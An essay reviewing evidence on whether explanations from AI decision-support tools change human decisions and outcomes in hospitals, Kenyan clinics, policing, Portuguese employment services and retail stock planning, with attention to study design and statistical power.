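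Evidence on experience is more consistent for people working outside their specialty or early in their careers. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, explanations made physicians who were not radiologists more accurate but did not help radiologists. The junior doctors in the insulin experiment also gained most from sound explanations, but faulty explanations hurt them most. They make more mistakes that good advice can correct, but they are also less able to recognise a bad reason.

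### Easy cases and few errors

Some null results are weak evidence because the cases left little room for improvement. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases with a conversational AI that explained its advice through a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The experiment also varied how often the AI was wrong. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, which ranged from 95.5% with flowcharts to 97.3% with decision trees. Clinicians made only about 6 to 10 mistakes in the 220 decisions for each format. They had 90 seconds with each case before seeing the AI's advice and then chose from three answers, which probably made most errors easy to avoid.

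Clinicians took longest with flowchart explanations, averaging 106 seconds per case, compared with 88 for tables. They trusted highlighted text most, though it did not make them more accurate. When the AI was less reliable, they took about 14 seconds longer per case and trusted it much less, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. The study by Chu and colleagues had no group without explanations, so the clinicians might have noticed just as well from the AI's answers alone.

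Other experiments can't test whether explanations help clinicians catch the AI's errors, because the AI makes none. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024), 121 clinicians saw photographs of patients' throats along with AI predictions and one of three kinds of supporting information. They were more accurate than with a standard checklist of symptoms. But the AI was right in every case, so any explanation that led clinicians to follow it more often would also have made them more accurate.

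Even experiments that include wrong advice often include too little to detect whether explanations help. Suppose clinicians normally follow half of the wrong advice they receive, and an explanation reduces this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers comparing two separate groups would need about 385 decisions on wrong advice in each group, and more if each clinician makes several of them. The neurosurgeons faced wrong advice 89 times in total, although comparing each doctor with themselves makes better use of a small sample. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues allowed for nearly 700 such decisions in each group. Their result rules out the possibility that heatmaps reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, but heatmaps could still recover half of the lost accuracy.

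## Hospital and clinic tools in daily use: what changed patient care

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians treating real patients to see a tool's advice with or without its reasons. Researchers have instead compared a whole tool with ordinary care, or patients whose doctors responded quickly to an alert with patients whose doctors did not. Neither comparison can show how much the explanation itself affected outcomes.

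Even studies of whole tools seldom measure patient outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, most of which measured short-term task performance. Explanations or displays of uncertainty featured prominently in 53 of the studies. Of these, 38 reported benefits and 22 reported that some formats increased mental effort or encouraged over-reliance, so at least seven reported both.

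### Sepsis alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, estimates from hospital records whether a patient is developing sepsis. When it issues an alert, the doctor opens a page in the patient's record and confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information is available. The doctor can also order treatment from this page. The page lists the measurements the model used, with a star next to the most important ones. To choose these, the software replaces each value with the population average and ranks the measurements by how much the predicted risk changes. The page doesn't show doctors the size of each effect.

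In a 2022 *Nature Medicine* study, Adams, Henry and colleagues examined patient outcomes at five hospitals that had used TREWS to monitor about 590,000 patients. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill patients were, the researchers found that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

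This comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the doctors of both groups had access to the same page with the same stars. It can't fully isolate the effect of the alert either, because nobody assigned patients to prompt or slow confirmation, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, calls the study a trial. A doctor may confirm an alert within minutes for a patient with a high fever and an obvious infection, but take much longer for an elderly patient who is only confused. The second patient may be more likely to die for reasons that the records don't fully capture. Doctors on a quiet ward may also confirm alerts faster and give better care in general.

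Other research suggests that sepsis alerts can help, but again it doesn't separately measure the effect of explaining the alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower where hospitals used an alert system. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a randomized trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care.

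### How clinicians came to trust TREWS

Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of TREWS alerts, and for 73% within three hours. By contrast, according to the commentary, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of hospital record software. The Epic model produced many false alarms, so the difference doesn't show that stars or any other feature of the TREWS page made doctors more likely to respond.

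Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at one of the hospitals, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months. None fully understood the model. Some wrongly thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. The clinicians did not think understanding the reasoning behind a particular alert would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore which measurements had mattered most.

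The clinicians had come to trust the system in other ways, by seeing how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues or department heads recommend it, and learning how the developers had tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the physician's own. When asked what would convince them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned trial evidence and having dismissed an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

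This is conviction, the belief that a tool is worth following, whether or not the person understands how it works. Clinicians still did not accept every alert, and confirmed sepsis in only 38% of those they evaluated. They could also check an alert against the patient, not just the explanation. At clinicians' request, the developers had made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert, so a doctor at the bedside could usually see whether something was wrong. That may have made alerts easier to check than any list of measurements could, but it also meant a later warning.

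The interviews are limited evidence about what explanations do. Twenty people at one hospital described their own behaviour, and people don't always know what influences them. A doctor might have noticed a blood pressure reading because of the star next to it and not remembered this later. Some of the researchers had also helped develop TREWS.

### Nurses as a link between model and doctor

Duke University Hospital began using Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model, in its emergency department in 2018. Specially trained nurses monitored the model's risk scores on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctor about patients at high risk. The doctor then decided whether to treat.

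*The Human Body Is a Black Box* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) reports that the project's developers put less effort into explaining individual predictions than into working out the problem with staff, building relationships, respecting doctors' discretion and collecting feedback. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how much work this left to the nurses. They had to find suitable moments and tactful ways to call doctors who outranked them, and they often read the patient's chart first so they could answer questions.

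A nurse who has read the chart can tell the doctor that the patient's breathing has become faster since noon, which gives the doctor something to check. But this is the nurse's reason for concern and may not be what produced the model's score. It could still be more useful than a faithful explanation of the score, because the nurse can drop a false alarm before it reaches the doctor and can answer follow-up questions. These accounts describe how people worked with the tool and do not show how much the calls improved patients' health.

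CONCERN, an early-warning system used in two other US health systems, also passes on what nurses know. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to take extra measurements and write more notes, often before the vital signs clearly worsen. The model detects these patterns and shows everyone on the care team a green, yellow or red icon. Double-clicking the icon opens a screen with details of the prediction.

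*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) covered 60,893 hospital stays in 74 units, which were randomly assigned to show the icon or provide usual care. Death was the first serious event for 181 patients in the CONCERN group (0.5%) and 265 in the usual-care group (1.0%). After adjustment, patients in the CONCERN group had a 35.6% lower risk of death and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, and were 24.9% more likely to be transferred unexpectedly to intensive care.

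More transfers may be a good sign if doctors were moving patients before it was too late. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (2026), a meta-analysis of randomized trials, did not rank monitoring methods by their effect on transfers, because a transfer can mean either that a patient got worse or that staff responded properly. The additional transfers in the CONCERN group could also make the fall in deaths look larger than it was. Rossetti and colleagues followed each patient only until the first serious event, so a patient who was unexpectedly moved to intensive care and later died there would apparently not count as a death.

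The trial is still much stronger evidence than the TREWS comparison, because researchers assigned the tool to units at random. But it can't show whether the explanation contributed, because the CONCERN units had both the icon and the screen of details, and the other units had neither. A doctor who saw a red icon and went straight to the patient would have benefited from the warning without reading any reasons.

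### A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a Kenyan primary care provider, uses a tool called AI Consult that gives clinicians reasons with its alerts. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. While the officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, which returns a colour, a rationale for it and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, and yellow appears as a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, although they can still leave their decision unchanged.

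An earlier version of the tool gave feedback only when officers asked for it. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the automatic version, which Penda gave to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Independent physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool checked the records of 5,666 visits for errors.

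For the first month, Penda trained the officers but did little else to encourage them. They left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the control group, for whom the tool ran invisibly. Penda then began an active rollout, in which respected colleagues at each clinic coached other officers and clinical leaders discussed real cases where someone had acted on a red alert. Each officer also learned how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers.

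| | First month | Active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left with a red alert, officers with the tool | 35–40% at the start | fell to 20% |
| Visits left with a red alert, control group | 35–40% at the start | about 40% |
| Reduction in history-taking errors | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Reduction in errors in choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% (could be chance) | 16.0% |
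| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% (could be chance) | 12.7% |

Judging by the reported figures, treatment errors still occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool during the active rollout, compared with about 57% without it.

AI Consult was designed to give a rationale in both periods, so supplying reasons was not enough to make officers act on the alerts. But peer support may not explain all of the improvement. During the first month, some alerts arrived too slowly to be useful, and red alerts were not always visible. Penda fixed these problems and adjusted the thresholds for each colour, so officers in the second period had a better tool as well as more encouragement. A fair test of peer support would have given all officers the same version of the tool and coached only some of them.

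Penda mainly tracked progress by the share of visits that ended with a red alert, which measures compliance. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and 34% of those that ended with a green one, so the alerts carried useful information and compliance alone could have reduced errors.

Officers with the tool also started to avoid some mistakes before it flagged them. The share of their visits with a red first response fell from 45% to 35%, while the control group's share stayed at 45–50%. They may have learned from the rationales, or simply from seeing which entries triggered a red alert.

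### Results for patients in Kenya

Fewer errors in the records did not clearly lead to better health. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients seen by officers with AI Consult said about a week later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients seen by officers without it. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

A later trial, published in June 2026, had much more complete follow-up. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as failed if, for example, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency care or had a missed diagnosis within 14 days.

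Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The reversal probably occurred because patients were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 329 patients with AI Consult and only 24 without it, so the raw rates partly compare different clinics. The adjusted result was not statistically significant and is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so neither figure establishes a benefit.

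Reviewers rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate when officers had AI Consult. Some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into them. The tool made no clear difference to whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly.

The tool can still matter a great deal to one patient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits AI Consult with helping her notice a whooshing sound in an infant's heart. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. A trial of this size could easily miss the effect of a few such cases.

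Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in 28.4%.

Since so little of the advice was bad, most of the unjustified responses must have been failures to use good advice, even though each alert included a written rationale. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, because the researchers wanted to learn what it does in ordinary conditions. The lack of incentives may have weakened the tool's effect.

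### Radiologists who could not question the result

Penda's officers could read a reason and still disregard it. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is an observational study of radiologists at a large US hospital whose AI tools gave no reasons. The radiologists used the tools to look for breast cancer or lung cancer, or to estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray.

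In all three departments, the AI's results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement, with no explanation. This left radiologists less certain than before. They could look again, but each extra look took time from the next patient. Radiologists in the breast cancer and bone age departments generally did not use the AI's results in their final decisions.

Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results. They had developed ways to question those results, such as going back to the scan to work out what the AI might have responded to and reconsidering their own reasoning. In effect, they constructed the missing explanation themselves, which took effort and worked best when the image contained something they could inspect.

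The fieldwork shows that experts can ignore a tool because it gives no reasons, but it doesn't show that adding reasons would have improved their diagnoses. The three departments had different tasks and tools, and the researchers did not measure how often the final decisions were right. If the AI in the breast cancer department was less accurate than the radiologists, ignoring it may have been sensible. In the JAMA experiment, heatmaps did little to stop a biased model from misleading hospital clinicians, so reasons that make doctors engage with a tool could also lead them to accept its mistakes.

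### Features of earlier systems that worked

Hospitals were using computerised advice, mostly reminders based on fixed rules, long before machine learning became common. Researchers have compared dozens of randomized trials to find which features the successful systems shared. This method, called meta-regression, can cover many more features than a single trial, but the features were not randomly assigned.

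In a 2005 *BMJ* paper, Kawamoto and colleagues analysed 70 trials. Four features were independently associated with better clinical practice: advice that appeared automatically, advice at the time and place of the decision, a recommended action rather than just an assessment, and delivery by computer. The researchers also recorded whether each system gave reasons for its advice, but this was not an independent predictor. Penda's experience fits the finding on automatic advice, since officers often failed to use the version of AI Consult they had to open themselves.

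Roshanov and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion in a 2013 *BMJ* analysis of 162 trials. Systems that required clinicians to give a reason for overriding the advice had about 11 times the odds of success, although the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 64. Systems that also advised patients had 2.8 times the odds. Systems that presented advice within electronic charts or ordering software were less likely to succeed, perhaps because clinicians already saw too many alerts there.

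Asking clinicians to justify an override reverses the usual arrangement, in which the software provides the explanation. It may make them reconsider a hasty rejection, but it also makes following the advice the easier choice, so it could raise compliance with wrong recommendations as well as right ones. The older trials mostly tested reminders based on accepted guidelines, and researchers usually wanted more compliance with those. It is less safe to assume that more compliance is good when the advice comes from a model that makes errors nobody anticipated.

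Roshanov and colleagues also found that the odds of success were about four times as high when a system's own developers evaluated it. Developers may be better at introducing their systems, or they may be more inclined to design and report studies that favour those systems. The 2025 Kenyan study therefore calls for some caution, because OpenAI funded it and staff of both Penda and OpenAI were among its authors.

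### What a live test of explanations would take

AI Consult would suit a direct test because the model returns the rationale separately from the colour and the suggested action. Penda could randomly hide the rationale from half of its officers and change nothing else. But the test would need many patients. If the rationale reduced treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8%, researchers would need about 73,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to allow for similarities between patients of the same officer.

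Treatment errors are far more common and would be easier to study. About 4,400 reviewed visits per group would be enough to detect a fall from 50% to 47%, before making the same allowance. But a study of that size wouldn't show whether officers had become more selective, because bad advice is rare. As in the clinician experiments, researchers would need about 385 cases of bad advice per group to detect a moderate improvement. If 4.2% of red alerts are bad, as in the 2026 trial, experts would have to review roughly 9,200 red alerts per group to find that many.

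## Policing and public services: explanations against officers' own judgement

Doctors who dismiss a sepsis alert often learn within a day or two whether the patient had sepsis. Police officers get much less feedback on a model's predictions. If they patrol a street where a model predicted a burglary and none happens, the model may have been wrong, or the patrol may have deterred the burglar. When officers seldom find out whether advice was right, the easiest way to judge it is to compare it with what they would have done anyway.

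### Advice that matches intuition

In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether explanations change how Dutch officers respond to advice that fits or contradicts their intuition. The 124 participants read up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the offenders had fled and the officer had to choose one of two places to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place they would naturally choose. For the cash machine robbery, officers favoured the motorway entrance because robbers usually escape in fast cars.

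The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the intuitive place and whether it gave a reason. The reason for the motorway entrance was that robbery suspects often flee by motorway, and the reason for the other place was that going there would stop suspects escaping into the neighbouring town. Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages across 294 completed scenarios.

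| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matched officers' intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice contradicted officers' intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted matching advice more, by 0.38 points in the researchers' statistical model. Explanations raised trust by only 0.13 points, which could be chance.

The true overall effect of explanations on trust could be anywhere from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.40, so the study rules out a large effect but not a modest one. The estimate is less precise for advice that contradicted officers' intuition, where an explanation would matter most. A rough calculation from the group averages gives a range from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 0.6 for such advice.

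The explanations were also weak. Each was a single sentence making a general point that most officers would already know. An explanation with new information, such as where a traffic camera had recorded the car, might have changed more officers' minds.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow advice that confirms their judgement, but the evidence that officers follow it is weaker. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. The reported figures imply that an officer with average trust followed it about 58% of the time, and one whose trust was a point higher about 64%. The researchers did not report how often officers followed advice that matched their judgement and advice that contradicted it, or test whether explanations directly changed their choices. The analysis also left out officers who chose a place without any AI advice. Their choices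 could have shown how many officers would have gone to the recommended place without the advice.

### Officers' judgement as a filter

Officers who accept only the advice they already agree with are using their own judgement to filter it. Suppose an officer chooses between two places on each of 100 call-outs. The officer alone would be right 70 times and the AI 80 times, and their mistakes are unrelated.

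| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's own choice right | 56 | 14 |
| Officer's own choice wrong | 24 | 6 |

The officer accepts the 62 recommendations that match their own choice and rejects the other 38, of which 14 were bad and 24 were good. The officer is therefore right 70 times, the same as without the AI.

As with contested loan applications, whether the filter does more good than harm depends on who is right more often when the officer and the AI disagree. Selten and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure this, because neither place in their scenarios was the correct one.

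A filter like this can easily be mistaken for selective reliance. The officer in this example follows 70% of the right advice and only 30% of the wrong advice, although the AI has not changed any decisions. To detect this, researchers need to ask for a choice before showing the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews.

The filter also lets through mistakes that the officer and the AI share. There are six in the example, but there could be many more if the AI learned from police records. If officers have long patrolled one neighbourhood more than others, the records will contain more crime from there. The AI will then recommend more patrols in that neighbourhood, and the officers will find the advice sensible. Selten and colleagues point out that removing the bias from the AI may not help, because its fairer advice would contradict the officers' intuition.

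### Retired officers and lay users

A later experiment used much more detailed explanations. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience to decide where to send patrols. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose a crime hotspot on a map, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. Some saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw an explanation as text, graphics or both. The explanations gave a confidence score, a similar past case and the percentage weight of each main factor, such as past crimes or the time of day.

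Retired officers who saw text and graphics together reported more trust in the AI than those who saw other formats (an average of 61 versus 41, on a scale from −100 to 100), but their decisions were no better. There were only about three officers per format (12 across four formats), so one enthusiastic person could account for much of the difference in trust. The sample is also far too small to show that explanations don't improve officers' decisions.

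The lay users provide stronger evidence, with 45 people per format. They found graphics, alone or with text, more useful than no explanation, but no format significantly changed their trust or made their reliance on the AI more appropriate. Twelve said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it took too much effort.

The task may have left explanations little chance to help. The AI was right in four of the eight rounds, and the investigation notes pointed to the right hotspot in five. Mehrotra and colleagues also set the AI's knowledge of the area as good in half of the rounds and poor in the other half, but the AI was right half the time in each set. Knowing how much data it had therefore could not help in spotting its errors.

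The notes stated how much experience the officer had of the area, and this was a much better clue. Whenever the officer had extensive experience, the notes were right. Someone who followed the notes in those rounds and the AI in the rest would have been right six times out of eight. The retired officers averaged about four correct choices and the lay users about three, so both groups could have improved, mainly by paying attention to the notes.

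Half of the retired officers said they worked out their own answer before looking at the AI's. Several participants in both groups welcomed the AI's advice when it agreed with them, which fits the pattern in Selten and colleagues' experiment.

### Questioning a burglary model in North Rhine-Westphalia

The explanations in both experiments were fixed, but officers might get more from a tool that lets them ask their own questions. In early 2025, Beer, Mindlin and colleagues tried such a tool with police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia (*Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*). The state's SKALA team predicts every week which residential areas face a higher risk of burglary. Analysts in regional police agencies evaluate the predictions and forward them to operational units, which may patrol those areas more intensively.

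Four analysts from three police units used a tool with a map and a menu of questions. They could ask, for example, which factors mattered most for an area or what would have changed its prediction. They liked getting immediate answers and seeing information they had previously lacked, such as the number of past crimes. Two said the tool improved their understanding of the model. One could not connect the tool's answers with their own idea of how SKALA made predictions.

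Part of the difficulty was that the tool explained its predictions with statistics, such as the number of burglaries within a certain distance and period or the average time between them, while the analysts thought in terms of motorway access, the season or how wealthy the residents were. One analyst said they would understand an explanation that an area was at low risk because its residents couldn't afford watches worth stealing.

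An explanation like that would be easier to use, but it could be false. The tool's model relied mainly on when and where past burglaries happened, so an explanation about watches might describe burglars reasonably well but misrepresent how the model made its prediction.

The tool's explanations may not have accurately reflected SKALA's model either. Beer and colleagues could not access the model for legal reasons, so they trained a substitute on past data and SKALA's classifications. The substitute identified only about a quarter to a half of the risk areas, depending on the region. This was good enough to study how analysts use such a tool, but not to help them find errors in SKALA's actual predictions.

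Beer and colleagues also noticed that explanations can make an analyst's job harder. An analyst who receives only SKALA's list of risk areas can pass it on without taking responsibility for the uncertainty, but one who sees the weak statistical evidence behind a prediction has to decide whether it justifies sending a patrol. The researchers did not measure whether the tool changed any such decisions or what happened to burglary rates.

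In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) draw on work at the Netherlands Police Lab for Artificial Intelligence to argue that explanations are one of several influences on reliance, including the officer, the task and the organisation. In their view, a good explanation gives the officer reasons for following the advice, rejecting it or checking it against another source. Officers can check the advice only if they have another source and time to use it.

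The organisation also determines how freely officers can act on their doubts. Selten and colleagues cite a comparison by Meijer and colleagues, who found that Dutch police treated a predictive system as a "helping hand", while German officers had less freedom to depart from a similar system's advice. The same explanation could therefore lead Dutch officers to override the system but German officers only to disagree privately.

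### The intelligence officers who replaced the predictions

Police forces can also have a specialist interpret the model for everyone else. *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is a 31-month study of this arrangement in the Dutch police. The model, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), divided the country into small squares and predicted where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft were most likely. It used 47 variables on past crime and the local population. Intelligence officers, who had previously done low-status database searches, prepared the predictions for the managers who decided where to send patrols.

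At first, the intelligence officers copied all the predictions from the map into lists and passed them on without giving reasons. The lists typically covered 28 time slots and 56 locations, and managers found them too broad to use.

The intelligence officers then tried to find out why the model had flagged each area. The data scientists gave them a list of all the variables but could not easily show which ones had driven a particular prediction, and said the model's reasoning was too complex for people to follow. This is surprising because CAS used logistic regression, a standard statistical method whose score, on a logarithmic scale, is an exact sum of contributions from each variable. The data scientists could therefore probably have produced a list of reasons like the loan evaluator's, although the variables might have meant as little to the intelligence officers as they did to the German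 analysts.

Without such a list, the intelligence officers looked for reasons in police records and asked patrol officers what they knew about the area. They cut each report to five time slots and two locations, and removed predictions that seemed implausible, such as burglaries where there had been none the week before. They added details about poor locks or possible suspects. Managers found these reports much more useful, but the intelligence officers' reasons may have had nothing to do with why CAS had flagged the area.

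This work also exposed what look like real errors. The intelligence officers worked out that CAS often predicted morning burglaries because, when residents had been out from eight until six, it counted the burglary as happening at eight. They suggested a better method, but the data scientists insisted that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. The intelligence officers also reported that CAS was predicting car break-ins where cars were not allowed, but a data scientist replied that the place was a parking area.

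Eventually, the intelligence officers stopped relying on CAS. They had their local IT desk build a simpler tool for sorting and analysing past crimes. They made their own recommendations and sometimes used CAS to double-check them. By then they were giving managers a single slide with brief advice and no source. The managers usually followed the advice and did not know that the officers had replaced the model's predictions with their own.

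The managers ended up believing in CAS, while the intelligence officers, who had worked directly with its predictions, had lost confidence in it. One manager said that CAS gave direction to police work, while an intelligence officer said that the department hardly needed it any more. The managers never received an explanation of the model's reasoning. They trusted concise advice from colleagues who understood their work. Doctors at Duke University Hospital similarly dealt with nurses who had read the patient's chart, but those nurses were still passing on the model's warnings.

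Waardenburg and colleagues did not test whether the intelligence officers' recommendations were better than the model's. While the intelligence officers were still interpreting CAS predictions, burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, and the station won a national award. Managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. But the intelligence officers were already discarding most of its predictions by then, and the fall could have had other causes, such as criminals moving from burglary to cybercrime.

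### Crime in Shreveport and Chicago

Two American evaluations tested more directly whether predictions reduce crime. Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, used a model to identify small areas at higher risk of property crime and sent special operations teams there. According to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a research summary, the department updated its predictions every month using data that included past property crime and juvenile arrests.

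Researchers from RAND, a US research organisation, compared districts that used these predictions with districts that ran similar operations using conventional crime maps. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) states that all the districts in the first group used the prediction model as planned, but it reports no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime. The experiment included only a few districts, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

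The districts were less consistent in the tactics they used in response to the predictions. Commanders and officers were supposed to meet monthly to agree on a strategy for the areas the model had flagged, but these meetings did not take place. The result therefore doesn't show whether the predictions or the police response was poor.

In a 2013 pilot, Chicago's police department gave local commanders a list of 426 people whom an algorithm had identified as most likely to be involved in gun violence. In a 2016 evaluation, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of RAND found that people on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had little guidance on how to use the list, and the researchers suggest that some may have used it to find suspects for unsolved cases.

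Knowing the reasons for a prediction might have helped officers in both cities choose a response, even if it never helped them spot an error. A Dutch intelligence officer told Waardenburg and colleagues that he would recommend patrols if CAS had flagged an area because of past crimes, but would advise people there to improve their security if it had flagged the area because its residents were wealthy. Similarly, a person on Chicago's list because gunmen had recently shot two of his friends may need protection more than surveillance. Neither evaluation tested this, because neither compared predictions with and without reasons.

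None of these policing studies links explanations to changes in crime, stops or wrongful arrests. A force could test this by showing explanations only to officers in randomly chosen districts, but counts of drug offences could mislead. Officers find more of these offences where they spend more time, so an explanation that persuaded them to follow every prediction could make the model look more accurate. Burglaries reported by residents would be a better measure because they depend less on where officers patrol. Stops that uncover nothing, and arrests where prosecutors later drop the case, would give some indication of the harm done by following bad advice.

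### Employment counsellors in Portugal

A rare field test of explanations in public services took place at Portugal's public employment service, where counsellors interview jobseekers and decide what support to offer them. *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, an earlier study of the same kind of tool, describes how an estimate of each person's risk of long-term unemployment informs those decisions.

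In the field experiment, counsellors saw the model's assessment of a jobseeker's risk, kept it or replaced it with their own, and rated their confidence in the final assessment. One group also saw a feature attribution, and a control group did not. The design therefore isolates the effect of the explanation, unlike most hospital studies and the evaluations in Shreveport and Chicago.

Martínez de Rituerto De Troya, Bell and Ghani (2021), in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*, report that explanations on average slightly increased counsellors' confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions. However, *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?* (2022) found that counsellors became relatively more confident when the explanation named factors they already believed were strong causes of unemployment.

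Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, found that counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included a factor that conflicted with their beliefs. They argue that the conflict draws a counsellor's attention to that factor and away from others that matter. Suppose a counsellor believes a university degree always helps, but the explanation lists a jobseeker's degree as raising the risk. The counsellor may fixate on this apparent mistake, lower the score and give too little attention to the jobseeker's two years out of work.

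Officers in the Dutch experiment judged recommendations by whether they matched their own views. The Portuguese counsellors seem to have judged the model's individual reasons the same way. An odd reason can be a useful warning, as it was for the Chinese loan evaluators who caught more errors when the model's reasons contradicted each other. But an operator may be wrong to reject a reason merely because it conflicts with their beliefs.

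These three papers probably describe the same field intervention, or overlapping parts of it, so they should not count as three independent results. The service could hide the factors that counsellors tend to dispute. This might prevent some bad overrides, but the explanation would then omit some of the reasons that most need checking.

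## Retail stock and pricing: staff who understand the model and overrule it

Retailers soon learn whether they were right to override a model, whereas police officers and employment counsellors rarely find out. A bad decision about stock or prices leads to empty shelves or unsold clothes within weeks. Retailers also make thousands of these decisions, so they can study how overrides affect sales.

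At Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, planners decide how many of each product to send to each store. A store that gets too few handbags runs out (a stockout) and loses sales, while one that gets too many is left with a surplus that another store could have sold. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) used these decisions to test whether people work better with a model they can understand.

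### A readable rule and an opaque model

Planners made half of their decisions with advice from a readable model and half with advice from an opaque one. According to Sara Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from MIT's business school, the readable model was a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks. Suppose the weights were 50%, 30% and 20%, starting with the latest week, and a store had sold 10, 6 and 4 of a handbag. The forecast would be:

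0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.6

A planner can do this calculation on paper and see that last week's ten sales account for most of the result. The opaque model used machine learning to find patterns in 16 weeks of data, including promotions and holidays, and planners couldn't trace how it produced a number.

Both models gave advice that conflicted with the planners' first judgement. Planners accepted more of the opaque model's advice and performed better with it. Where the two models were about equally good, overruling the readable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue. Brown reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

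The experiment is unusual because it measured sales as well as decisions. But it compared a readable model with an opaque one, so it doesn't show how planners would have responded if the opaque model's advice had come with an explanation, such as a bar chart or a written rationale.

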